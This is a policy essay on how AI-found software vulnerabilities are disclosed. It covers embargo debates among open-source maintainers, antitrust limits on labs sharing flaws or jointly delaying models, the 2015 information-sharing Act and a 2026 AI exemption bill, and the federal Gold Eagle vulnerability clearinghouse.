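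Some maintainers had reached a similar conclusion in the spring. In a message on The Mail Archive (2026), the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk of others finding the same flaw. He worried that AI companies train on what users type, so one researcher's discovery might make the next person's easier. In the Openwall mailing list discussion that followed, the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, then merges and releases the fix. He argues that users stay exposed every day that maintainers wait, and that a determined attacker could find the flaw by running a small model several times. According to a later Openwall message, the Linux kernel project and the makers of three widely used programs for looking up internet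 addresses hold similar views.

Removing the details may not hide much. Another commenter on Hacker News, who had built a tool to watch for quiet security fixes, reported that models of the GPT-5.5 class could identify them quite reliably. Tarreau's method therefore depends on publishing the release almost immediately after the fix.

Others on the Openwall list thought dropping embargoes would slow maintainers down. One participant argued that each urgent release interrupts other work, so projects should save them for emergencies. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. He considered merging fixes into the public code as soon as they were written, but decided to keep his existing process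 for now.

In May, a participant on Openwall raised a possible compromise, which is to drop the embargo and move faster when a duplicate report arrives. OpenSSL's maintainers did this with Heartbleed. This approach relies on evidence about the particular flaw instead of assuming that every flaw an AI finds is easy for others to find. However, if the second finder is a criminal, the project won't get a duplicate report.

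Red Hat's Emily Fox has taken the other side of the dispute, arguing for keeping a process based on trust. The company has offered a principle and a procedure but no evidence comparable to Madhavapeddy's experiment. Still, the events of October partly support its position. PHP's embargo lasted 57 days from Wiz's report until the leak, and the team could ship patches for four versions within a day of the leak. The Zero Day Initiative's Linux flaws had no embargo, and several still had no fix in any released kernel days later. But the PHP embargo also hid a month in which nobody was writing a fix, and it didn't prevent the attack attempt on October 17.

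The cohttp case is a stronger argument against leaving a fix in public view than against keeping one private. Four people reviewed the cohttp fix, according to OCaml's *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, and they could probably have done so in a private copy of the code. In September, Willison and a colleague spent almost a week repairing flaws in Datasette, Willison's open-source data tool, in a shared private repository. Working privately is harder for the Linux kernel, where many developers review changes in public. An embargo still seems worthwhile while somebody is working on a fix that outsiders can't see. Once the fix is visible or work on it has stopped, secrecy mostly helps whoever finds the flaw next.

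Faster releases by maintainers don't protect anyone until operators install them. Canonical has moved Ubuntu's kernel updates to a two-week cycle. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of CVEs had grown too quickly for its old process. Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. The workarounds may matter more than the cycle, because a fix that just misses one update could wait almost two weeks for the next.

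Installing every update immediately is also risky. Attackers have taken over programmers' accounts and used them to publish malicious versions of popular packages, so Willison recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version to give others time to spot tampering. That delay conflicts with patching within hours. Exempting security fixes from the waiting period would help, but an attacker who controls a package can label a malicious version as a security fix.

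## Staying within antitrust law

When a lab warns several vendors about a flaw, agrees on a publication date with them and leaves other companies out, competitors are deciding something together in private. Such arrangements are an antitrust concern because competitors have often used them to raise prices or keep newcomers out of a market. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sending a rival the details of a flaw carries little legal risk, but agreeing with the rival to hold back a product can break the law even if the reason is good.

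### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards that courts apply instead.

A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, meaning they are illegal even if they do no harm. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies then have to show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still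 win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

Public safety does not count as a benefit on its own. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies that cooperate on a flaw therefore have a stronger case if they argue that their customers get a better product. This is easy to argue for a patch, because security flaws make software worse.

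Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company is free to shorten its disclosure deadline on its own. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both plan to cut theirs from 90 days to 30, Anthropic in January 2027 for serious flaws and Project Zero in January 2028. These similar policies don't prove an agreement, though they would look more suspicious if the companies had discussed them privately beforehand.

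Lawyers are cautious because of the penalties. The Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing and similar conduct as a crime, and anyone who loses money can sue for three times the loss plus legal fees. If two labs agreed to hold back a model and a court found that this had cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the labs would owe $150 million in damages, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from either lab.

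### Passing a rival the details of a flaw

Suppose a lab finds the hypothetical flaw in the encryption library and sends a competing cloud company the location of the missing check, the exploit and a draft patch. Nothing in that message would help the two companies raise prices or divide up customers.

The Justice Department has long approved of such exchanges. Companies can ask it for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, asked about a program in which utilities would exchange information on security practices and vulnerabilities. The department had no objection as long as the utilities discussed only security, and not prices, purchasing or future products. In October 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a security firm whose TruSTAR service would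 let companies, including competitors, report attacks anonymously and work on remedies together.

Earlier in 2014, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, had issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They had found that some companies hesitated to share because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies wrote that antitrust law was not and should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", in a passage that Just Security quotes. They said they would apply the rule of reason, and noted that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

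The main risk is that companies will reveal sensitive business information while discussing the flaw. To plan an embargo, vendors have to discuss which products contain the library and how long the repair will take. If a device maker explains that it needs until March because its engineers are busy with a new router, its competitors learn about its business plans. The lab can avoid most of this by asking each vendor only whether it can be ready by a certain date. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could collect the answers, so that no vendor sees another's.

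Antitrust law generally does not require companies to warn a competitor. Sharing a flaw carries a small legal risk and keeping quiet carries almost none, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer silence even when it thinks sharing is lawful.

### Agreeing on a joint publication date

An embargo is an agreement among competitors about when each will improve its product. In that respect, it resembles conduct the Justice Department sued over in 1969. The large American carmakers had pooled their research on pollution controls, and the department alleged that they had also agreed to delay installing the devices and to avoid competing over them. The companies settled, so no court decided whether the arrangement was illegal.

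A vendor that ships a security patch early can put other vendors' customers in danger, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs to work. Suppose a distributor could ship a patch on Monday but agrees to wait until the end of the month, when a device maker will be ready. If a bank sued over the delay, the vendors could answer that waiting protected more machines overall. The bank might reply that two weeks would have been enough. The vendors' best defense would be a record, made at the time, of why they chose that date.

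An embargo is harder to defend when its terms go beyond what secrecy requires. There is good reason to press vendors to wait for the slowest participant if an early patch would reveal the flaw. But if a cloud company could protect its servers without revealing the change, making it wait only removes its advantage over slower competitors. An agreement not to advertise faster patching would be worse, because it would protect the vendors' reputations rather than their customers.

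The safest course is for the finder to choose the disclosure date and offer every vendor the same terms, which is close to how CERT/CC brings newcomers into an embargo. Each vendor then accepts the finder's terms to get the report instead of bargaining with its rivals. Embargoes have been routine for decades, and no prominent US antitrust case has challenged one, so the risk seems low if the embargo is short.

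### Giving a chosen group early access

A single company can usually choose whom it deals with. Anthropic picked the partners in Project Glasswing, so leaving out OpenAI was Anthropic's own decision. The legal question would be different if the partners chose one another.

In 1945, the Supreme Court held in a comparable case that Associated Press rules broke the Sherman Act. Member newspapers shared their news, but the rules barred them from selling it to outsiders and let them make it very hard for a competing paper to join. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply stores that had expelled a member, the Court said that excluding a competitor is not always illegal per se. The per se rule applies when the group has market power or controls something the excluded company needs to compete.

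A cloud company may need early notice of a critical flaw, as Joyent and other small providers found after Spectre. Suppose the five biggest cloud companies vote on who joins the early-notice list for the encryption library, and they turn down the sixth. The five have a good reason if that company leaked a secret last year. But if they have no written rule and admitted a smaller company the same week, the refusal looks like a boycott, an agreement among competitors to shut someone out.

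A group can lower its antitrust risk by publishing its admission criteria, such as whether the applicant ships its own fix, how many machines it supplies and whether it has kept earlier secrets. It also helps if someone who doesn't compete with the applicant decides. However, a list that admits everyone who qualifies will grow. A group that keeps the list short to prevent leaks should be able to show that it applied the limit to its friends as well.

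### Agreeing to delay a model

Suppose two labs each have a model that finds serious flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them, and they agree to keep both models off the market for three months. The agreement withholds products that customers want to buy. Felstead writes that a court could easily see a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, which past cases treat as one of the "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade".

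Schnabel and Crane also warn in Just Security that labs that coordinate limited releases of powerful models could be committing a per se violation. A judge applying the per se rule would not consider how many unfixed flaws the two models had found. The labs might also lose under the rule of reason, because they would be arguing that competition to release models is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from the engineers.

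A lab could lawfully hold back its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It could also agree to a government request, which Schnabel and Crane report is why OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The antitrust risk arises when labs make commitments to one another. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a lab releases a new frontier model. Several labs might accept 90 days if their rivals did the same, but an agreement among them to do so would create antitrust risk. Officials' approval would not remove that risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of federal officials.

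In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Associated Press report in Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers rely on public statements by the companies' leaders supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

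The plaintiffs have a difficult case. They must show that the companies agreed with one another, and similar behavior is not enough. Companies may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition. But the plaintiffs can cite public calls for a slowdown that rival chief executives made within a short period, and the companies have to pay lawyers to respond.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had examined the same problem in June, after an institute at Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead concluded that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

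### Guidance that the agencies withdrew

For more than 20 years, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyze a joint project and described "safety zones", conditions under which they would normally not challenge one.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. Schnabel and Crane argue that the withdrawal increased uncertainty for AI companies. The biggest ones probably lost less, since the general safety zone applied only where the participants together held no more than 20% of a market. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity was separate from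 these guidelines.

In 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market research groups urged them to include advice on AI security. According to Schnabel and Crane, the agencies had issued no such advice by August.

Companies have other ways to reduce the risk. A federal law on joint research lets venture partners who notify the government limit a successful plaintiff's damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead notes that this law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with a joint delay. Companies can also ask for a business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

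Schnabel and Crane object that letters and opinions often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a flaw. But a company can apply before then. The utilities got their letter for a standing program, before they had any particular vulnerability to discuss. The Frontier Model Forum or a group of Linux distributors could likewise submit its rules for embargoes and membership now and use them for every later case. However, a letter states only the department's intentions and doesn't stop a customer or competitor from suing.

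### The same acts in Europe

Joint disclosures often include European companies, which also have to follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Restrictions by object, such as price-fixing, are roughly equivalent to per se violations in the United States. For other agreements, the European Commission or a court has to examine the effect on the market.

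Article 101 also contains an exception that US law lacks. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to produce such progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. An embargo that lets four vendors release patches together could fit these conditions well, though the vendors would have to prove that it met each one.

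In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. The three companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust gases with a liquid called AdBlue. The Commission did not object to their common filler neck for the AdBlue tank or to their joint work on the software that doses the liquid. For software flaws, this suggests that companies may work on a fix together but may not agree to keep their products less secure than each could make them.

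EU law encourages companies to share security information but does not exempt them from competition law. The 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, requires member states to let companies voluntarily exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Under its preamble, these arrangements should comply with EU competition rules. A US exemption would therefore not protect an American lab from the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

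### The exemption in the 2015 information-sharing Act

The 2014 statement described how two agencies would use their powers, but it did not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Schnabel and Crane say enough uncertainty remained that Congress acted 20 months later. Under the 2015 information-sharing Act, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help one another against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes.

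Congress defined "indicator" broadly enough to include information needed to describe or identify a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A description of the missing length check in the encryption library fits this definition, and so does the exploit. The patch is a defensive measure, because it mitigates a known vulnerability. The exemption extends to preventing threats, so it does not require that anyone has already attacked the library.

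Volunteer maintainers can also rely on the exemption, because the Act counts individuals and nonprofit groups, as well as companies, as private entities. The exemption also applies to state antitrust laws to the extent that those laws are consistent with federal law.

The exemption has several limits:

- Companies must share for a cybersecurity purpose, and an indicator contains only what is necessary to describe the threat or flaw. A vendor's sales figures do not qualify.
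- Congress gave no permission for price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing or boycotts. It also ruled out exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and future competitive plans.
- The exemption covers exchanges of information and assistance, with no clear protection for an agreement to hold back a product.
- A company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing.
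- Nobody has to share anything.

How the Act applies to an embargo is less certain. A company that receives a flaw report must obey any lawful restrictions the sender puts on sharing or using it. If the lab sends the report on condition that nobody publishes for 14 days, the vendors can say they are following the Act. An agreement among the vendors on when each will ship a fix is further from the Act's wording, which is another reason for the finder to set the date.

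### Lapses and stopgaps

The exemption lasts only as long as the Act does. Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired at the end of September 2025 during a funding dispute that led to a government shutdown. Congress revived the Act that November and has since extended it through short-term funding bills. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful" of lapses in the last two years.

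The most recent extension, in a stopgap funding bill, moved the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Senate passed the bill on August 8, and the House passed it by 370 votes to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap, which would extend the Act again and fund the government through March 19. Matishak reported that the Senate was still negotiating a larger year-end package.

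Most members of Congress who have taken a position want a longer renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for an extension through 2035, and a bipartisan Senate bill would do the same. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. Paul wants to add a provision that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Business groups have tried to get around Paul by asking for a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of the ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

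If the Act lapses, it still protects what companies did while it was in force, but not later exchanges in the same case. For example, if a lab sends a flaw report on December 5 under an embargo that runs until January 5, and the Act expires on December 11, the exemption covers the report but not an improved patch that the lab sends the following week. The companies would probably still be safe under the rule of reason, but their lawyers would have to assess the antitrust risk again during the embargo.

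Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. Members of an established group already have contracts, sharing routines and legal approval, so their behavior may not predict what a new group of AI labs would do.

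### A bill for AI risks

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105), a bipartisan bill modeled on the 2015 exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the House version (H.R. 9914). The legislation would protect the exchange of information or assistance about certain AI risks, as well as agreements to delay or limit AI systems because of those risks.

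The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to do one of six things:

- fall into the hands of, or serve, China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security, including through distillation;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
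- disrupt critical infrastructure or cause a loss of control over it, with serious effects on security or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or switch off the AI;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

To be protected, companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, which the bill defines as allowing other purposes no more than an insubstantial part. For example, two labs might delay their models both because the models are good at writing exploits and because neither lab has enough chips to serve its customers. They would lose the protection if the chip shortage played more than an insubstantial part in the decision.

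Companies would also have the burden of proof, because the exemption would be an affirmative defense. A company that was sued would have to show that it probably acted in good faith and for the right purpose. This protection is weaker than that of the 2015 Act, which directs courts to promptly dismiss any suit over sharing that followed its rules. A lab with a good defense under the bill might still spend years and a lot of money establishing it. Any company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

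Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the notice would not be public. The department could ask a court to stop an action that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the action was likely to increase AI risks overall, for example by letting a more reckless developer get ahead.

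The bill departs from the 2015 Act in two ways that matter for competition. First, the 2015 Act bars companies from using its exemption to exchange customer lists or future competitive plans, but the bill leaves both out of its list of forbidden exchanges. The omission may be deliberate, since labs can't agree to delay their models without discussing release plans. Second, the bill's list, which includes price-fixing and boycotts, covers only exchanges of information, not joint delays. The exclusive-purpose rule should still apply to a cartel disguised as a safety measure, but the companies' rivals would learn of the arrangement late because the notice is secret.

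### Whether the bill covers an ordinary software flaw

All six risks concern what AI might do or what might happen to it. The missing check in the encryption library existed before any model examined the code, and it would be just as dangerous if a person had found it, so on the most natural reading the bill does not cover it. In Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the sponsors describe the flaws they have in mind as ones affecting frontier AI systems.

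A lawyer could still argue that some flaws qualify. A model that finds the missing check and writes a working exploit could help someone build an offensive cyber weapon. The lab's report to its rivals would then relate to a covered risk, and patching the library would reduce that risk. This argument is strongest when the lab shares the flaw as evidence of what its model can do, and weak when the lab only wants the library repaired, because its main purpose is then to protect the library's users.

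The answer changes if the library runs on a lab's own servers and the flaw would let someone steal the model. That is a vulnerability to unauthorized access, so the bill would probably cover a warning to other labs that run the same code.

| | Likely treatment in a US court | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the details of a flaw | Rule of reason, very low risk | Covered | Covered if the flaw exposes an AI system to theft or misuse; otherwise doubtful |
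| Agreeing on a publication date | Rule of reason, low risk if short | Partly covered, best as a condition the sender sets | Same doubt as for the details |
| Choosing who gets early access | Depends on who chooses and why | No protection for a boycott | No protection for a boycott when sharing information |
| Delaying a model together | Possibly illegal per se | No clear protection | Covered after notice to the Justice Department |

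For most software flaws, the 2015 Act's exemption matters more than the proposed one. If the Act expired and Congress passed only the new bill, labs would have clearer permission to delay a model together than to tell one another about a flaw in an encryption library.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had, at one stage of the negotiations, secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in this year's defense bill. By early December there was no sign that Congress had enacted one.

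### Does fear of the law stop companies from cooperating?

Schnabel and Crane argue that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI companies don't cooperate more on security, though they acknowledge that commercial rivalry and personal feuds also play a part. Their evidence includes private remarks by employees of leading labs and testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. Meserole also said that distillation had helped cut the US lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

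When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that cooperating on unreleased models would attract regulators. His earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

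Even a small legal risk can discourage a lab from warning its rivals about a flaw. Suppose the lab's lawyers put the chance of a lawsuit over one warning at one in 500, and the cost of fighting it at $10 million. The warning then has an expected cost of $20,000. That is trivial compared with the damage a critical flaw can do, but the lab would pay it and its rivals would get the benefit.

But the evidence has weaknesses. The Law Reform Institute, through which Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier version of the proposal, advised the sponsors on the bill, and the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption. A company that does not want to help its competitors can also use legal advice as an excuse. The history of shared flaws gives the explanation only limited support. Google told some infrastructure companies about Heartbleed before Congress created any exemption. The exemption was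 in force during the Spectre embargo, yet a Google security engineer recalled that the companies were afraid to talk to one another. They may have feared leaks or breaking nondisclosure agreements.

Several critics distrust the companies' motives. FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the call for an exemption as "a ruse". The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies' proposed solutions all free them from ordinary law, including state law and the rules against collusion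 (The Capitol Forum, *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, 2026).

*AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts questioned in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without one risked a slippery slope.

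Much of the disagreement comes from people discussing different acts. The Chamber asked about rivals that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and Ferguson was responding to companies that wanted to agree on limits to development. Their doubts have little bearing on whether a lab may send a competitor a patch. Meserole's testimony is about sharing information and offers little support for joint delays.

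Guidance would probably be enough to reassure companies about sharing flaws and setting short embargoes, where the law is already favorable. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, and subscribers, not the government, filed the September suit. A long renewal of the 2015 exemption therefore seems worth having, and adding distillation to its definitions, as Daniel suggests, would address the Forum's main complaint.

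An exemption is harder to justify for joint delays, because a three-month pause that protects the public also protects the participants from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose came first. A government could avoid the problem by ordering the delay itself, so the labs wouldn't need an agreement. The government would then need enough information about the models and the unfixed flaws to decide when a delay was necessary and when to end it.

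## Bringing governments in

A government can warn hospitals about a flaw, or order its own agencies to patch, only if it knows the flaw exists. Companies have usually decided for themselves whether to tell officials, and nobody told the Department of Homeland Security about Spectre and Meltdown before they became public. In July 2026 the White House opened a central clearinghouse to receive, check, rank and pass on reports of flaws that AI models find. Reporting to it is voluntary, but China and the European Union require vendors to report some flaws within days or hours.

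### Whether to tell a government, and when

Government agencies can reach operators who aren't on any vendor's customer list. After the PHP leak in October, European and British agencies told organizations to get ready before a patch was available. Agencies can also require updates that vendors can only request. CISA, for example, can order federal agencies to update their servers within three days. Intelligence services may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests this could help developers decide which flaws to fix first.

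However, governments rarely write the patch, so they can do little with the details early in an embargo. The rule for telling one more vendor gives a rough idea of when to tell governments. Suppose a government runs 1 million machines with the invented encryption library, and the vendors in the embargo already cover 100 million. Its 1% share is above the 0.7% threshold for sharing a secret for 14 days but below the 1.5% threshold for 30 days, so the lab should tell that government in the last two weeks of a longer embargo. Telling it sooner makes sense if attackers are already using the flaw or if operators can protect themselves without a patch.

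Governments can leak, though Art Manion of CERT/CC knew of no leaks by the Homeland Security teams that handle such warnings. A government may also exploit the flaw. The National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, built an attack tool called EternalBlue from a flaw in Windows and kept the flaw secret for years. After the tool was stolen, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on some 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

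The finder also has to choose which government to tell. An American lab that tells only the US government gives US agencies a head start over agencies in Japan or Germany, where hospitals run the same library. Telling every friendly government on the same day is fairer, but each additional government could leak the flaw. The choice exists within countries too, since California announced its own AI cyber defense program in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A finder can leave the decision to CERT/CC, but foreign governments may not see it as neutral, because it is American and CISA has long sponsored its reporting platform.

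### How Gold Eagle works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and validate flaws, keep participants from all scanning the same code, decide which fixes matter most and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

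The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as July 2. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would triage and fix the flaws together. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives reports.

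CISA gave more details on August 14. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how Gold Eagle's software takes in reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure lead to a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform, where the finder, the vendors and a coordinator can work on a flaw together. Suppose two labs report the missing length check in the encryption library. If Gold Eagle works as intended, it recognizes that both reports describe the same flaw and opens a single case, so the maintainers hear about it once. The labs would struggle to compare reports themselves without showing each other their unfixed flaws.

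Reporters can stay anonymous in VINCE by using an email address that doesn't identify them, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that this limits their part in the discussion. On September 17 CISA moved to a new version, VINCE-NT, which it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) describes better tools for ranking reports and for handling cases with several vendors. CISA is moving its active cases over in stages, and it is unclear how Gold Eagle's reports fit into the change.

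The White House thanked open-source and infrastructure partners for their help with Gold Eagle without naming any. Officials said Gold Eagle would use commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. SC Media, in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), expected Anthropic to take part. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), inferred from the Treasury's statements that financial institutions would come first.

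At launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. By early December there was no public count of the reports it had received, the duplicates it had removed or the patches it had helped deliver. An opinion piece in CyberScoop had warned in July that the clearinghouse might become a committee that collects information and then stalls, and outsiders can't tell whether that has happened without such figures.

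### Questions the launch left open

On July 29 the law firm Mayer Brown, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), listed six questions the White House announcement had left open. CISA has since answered some of them.

| Question in July | Answer since then |
|---|---|
| Which AI developers, software companies and operators take part? | Mostly open. Officials named Mythos as a model they would use but gave no list of participants. |
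| Which software will Gold Eagle test, and will it share every finding in the same way? | Open. |
| How long will findings stay among participants, and may they warn their customers? | Partly answered. Qualifying reports enter VINCE, and CERT/CC's usual limit is 45 days. The position on customers is open. |
| What must vendors and operators promise to do? | Open. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix flaws. |
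| How will it deal with devices that are hard to patch, components from other companies and short-staffed operators? | Open. |
| How does it affect other federal programs and what regulators expect? | Mostly answered for programs: CISA says Gold Eagle supplements them. Open for regulators. |

Whether companies may warn their customers matters most to those that compete with one another. A cloud company that learns of a flaw through Gold Eagle might have to keep quiet, while a competitor that found the same flaw on its own could warn its customers.

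Regulators are a particular worry for banks. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury houses both Gold Eagle and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A bank that reports a weakness in its own systems would want a written promise that its supervisor won't see the report.

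Companies may be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, made this point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* and called for stronger legal protection. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing Act, and a senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act lapsed.

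### What experts object to

Some experts doubt that the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the private sector was already doing a great job. He said the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had tasked with raising awareness of flaws, instead of creating something new at the Treasury.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse would let companies capture their regulators and let officials see into companies' AI models. It favors voluntary disclosure under widely accepted norms, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. Glasswing is a weak example, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. A government clearinghouse wouldn't necessarily do better, because it would rely on the same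 volunteer maintainers.

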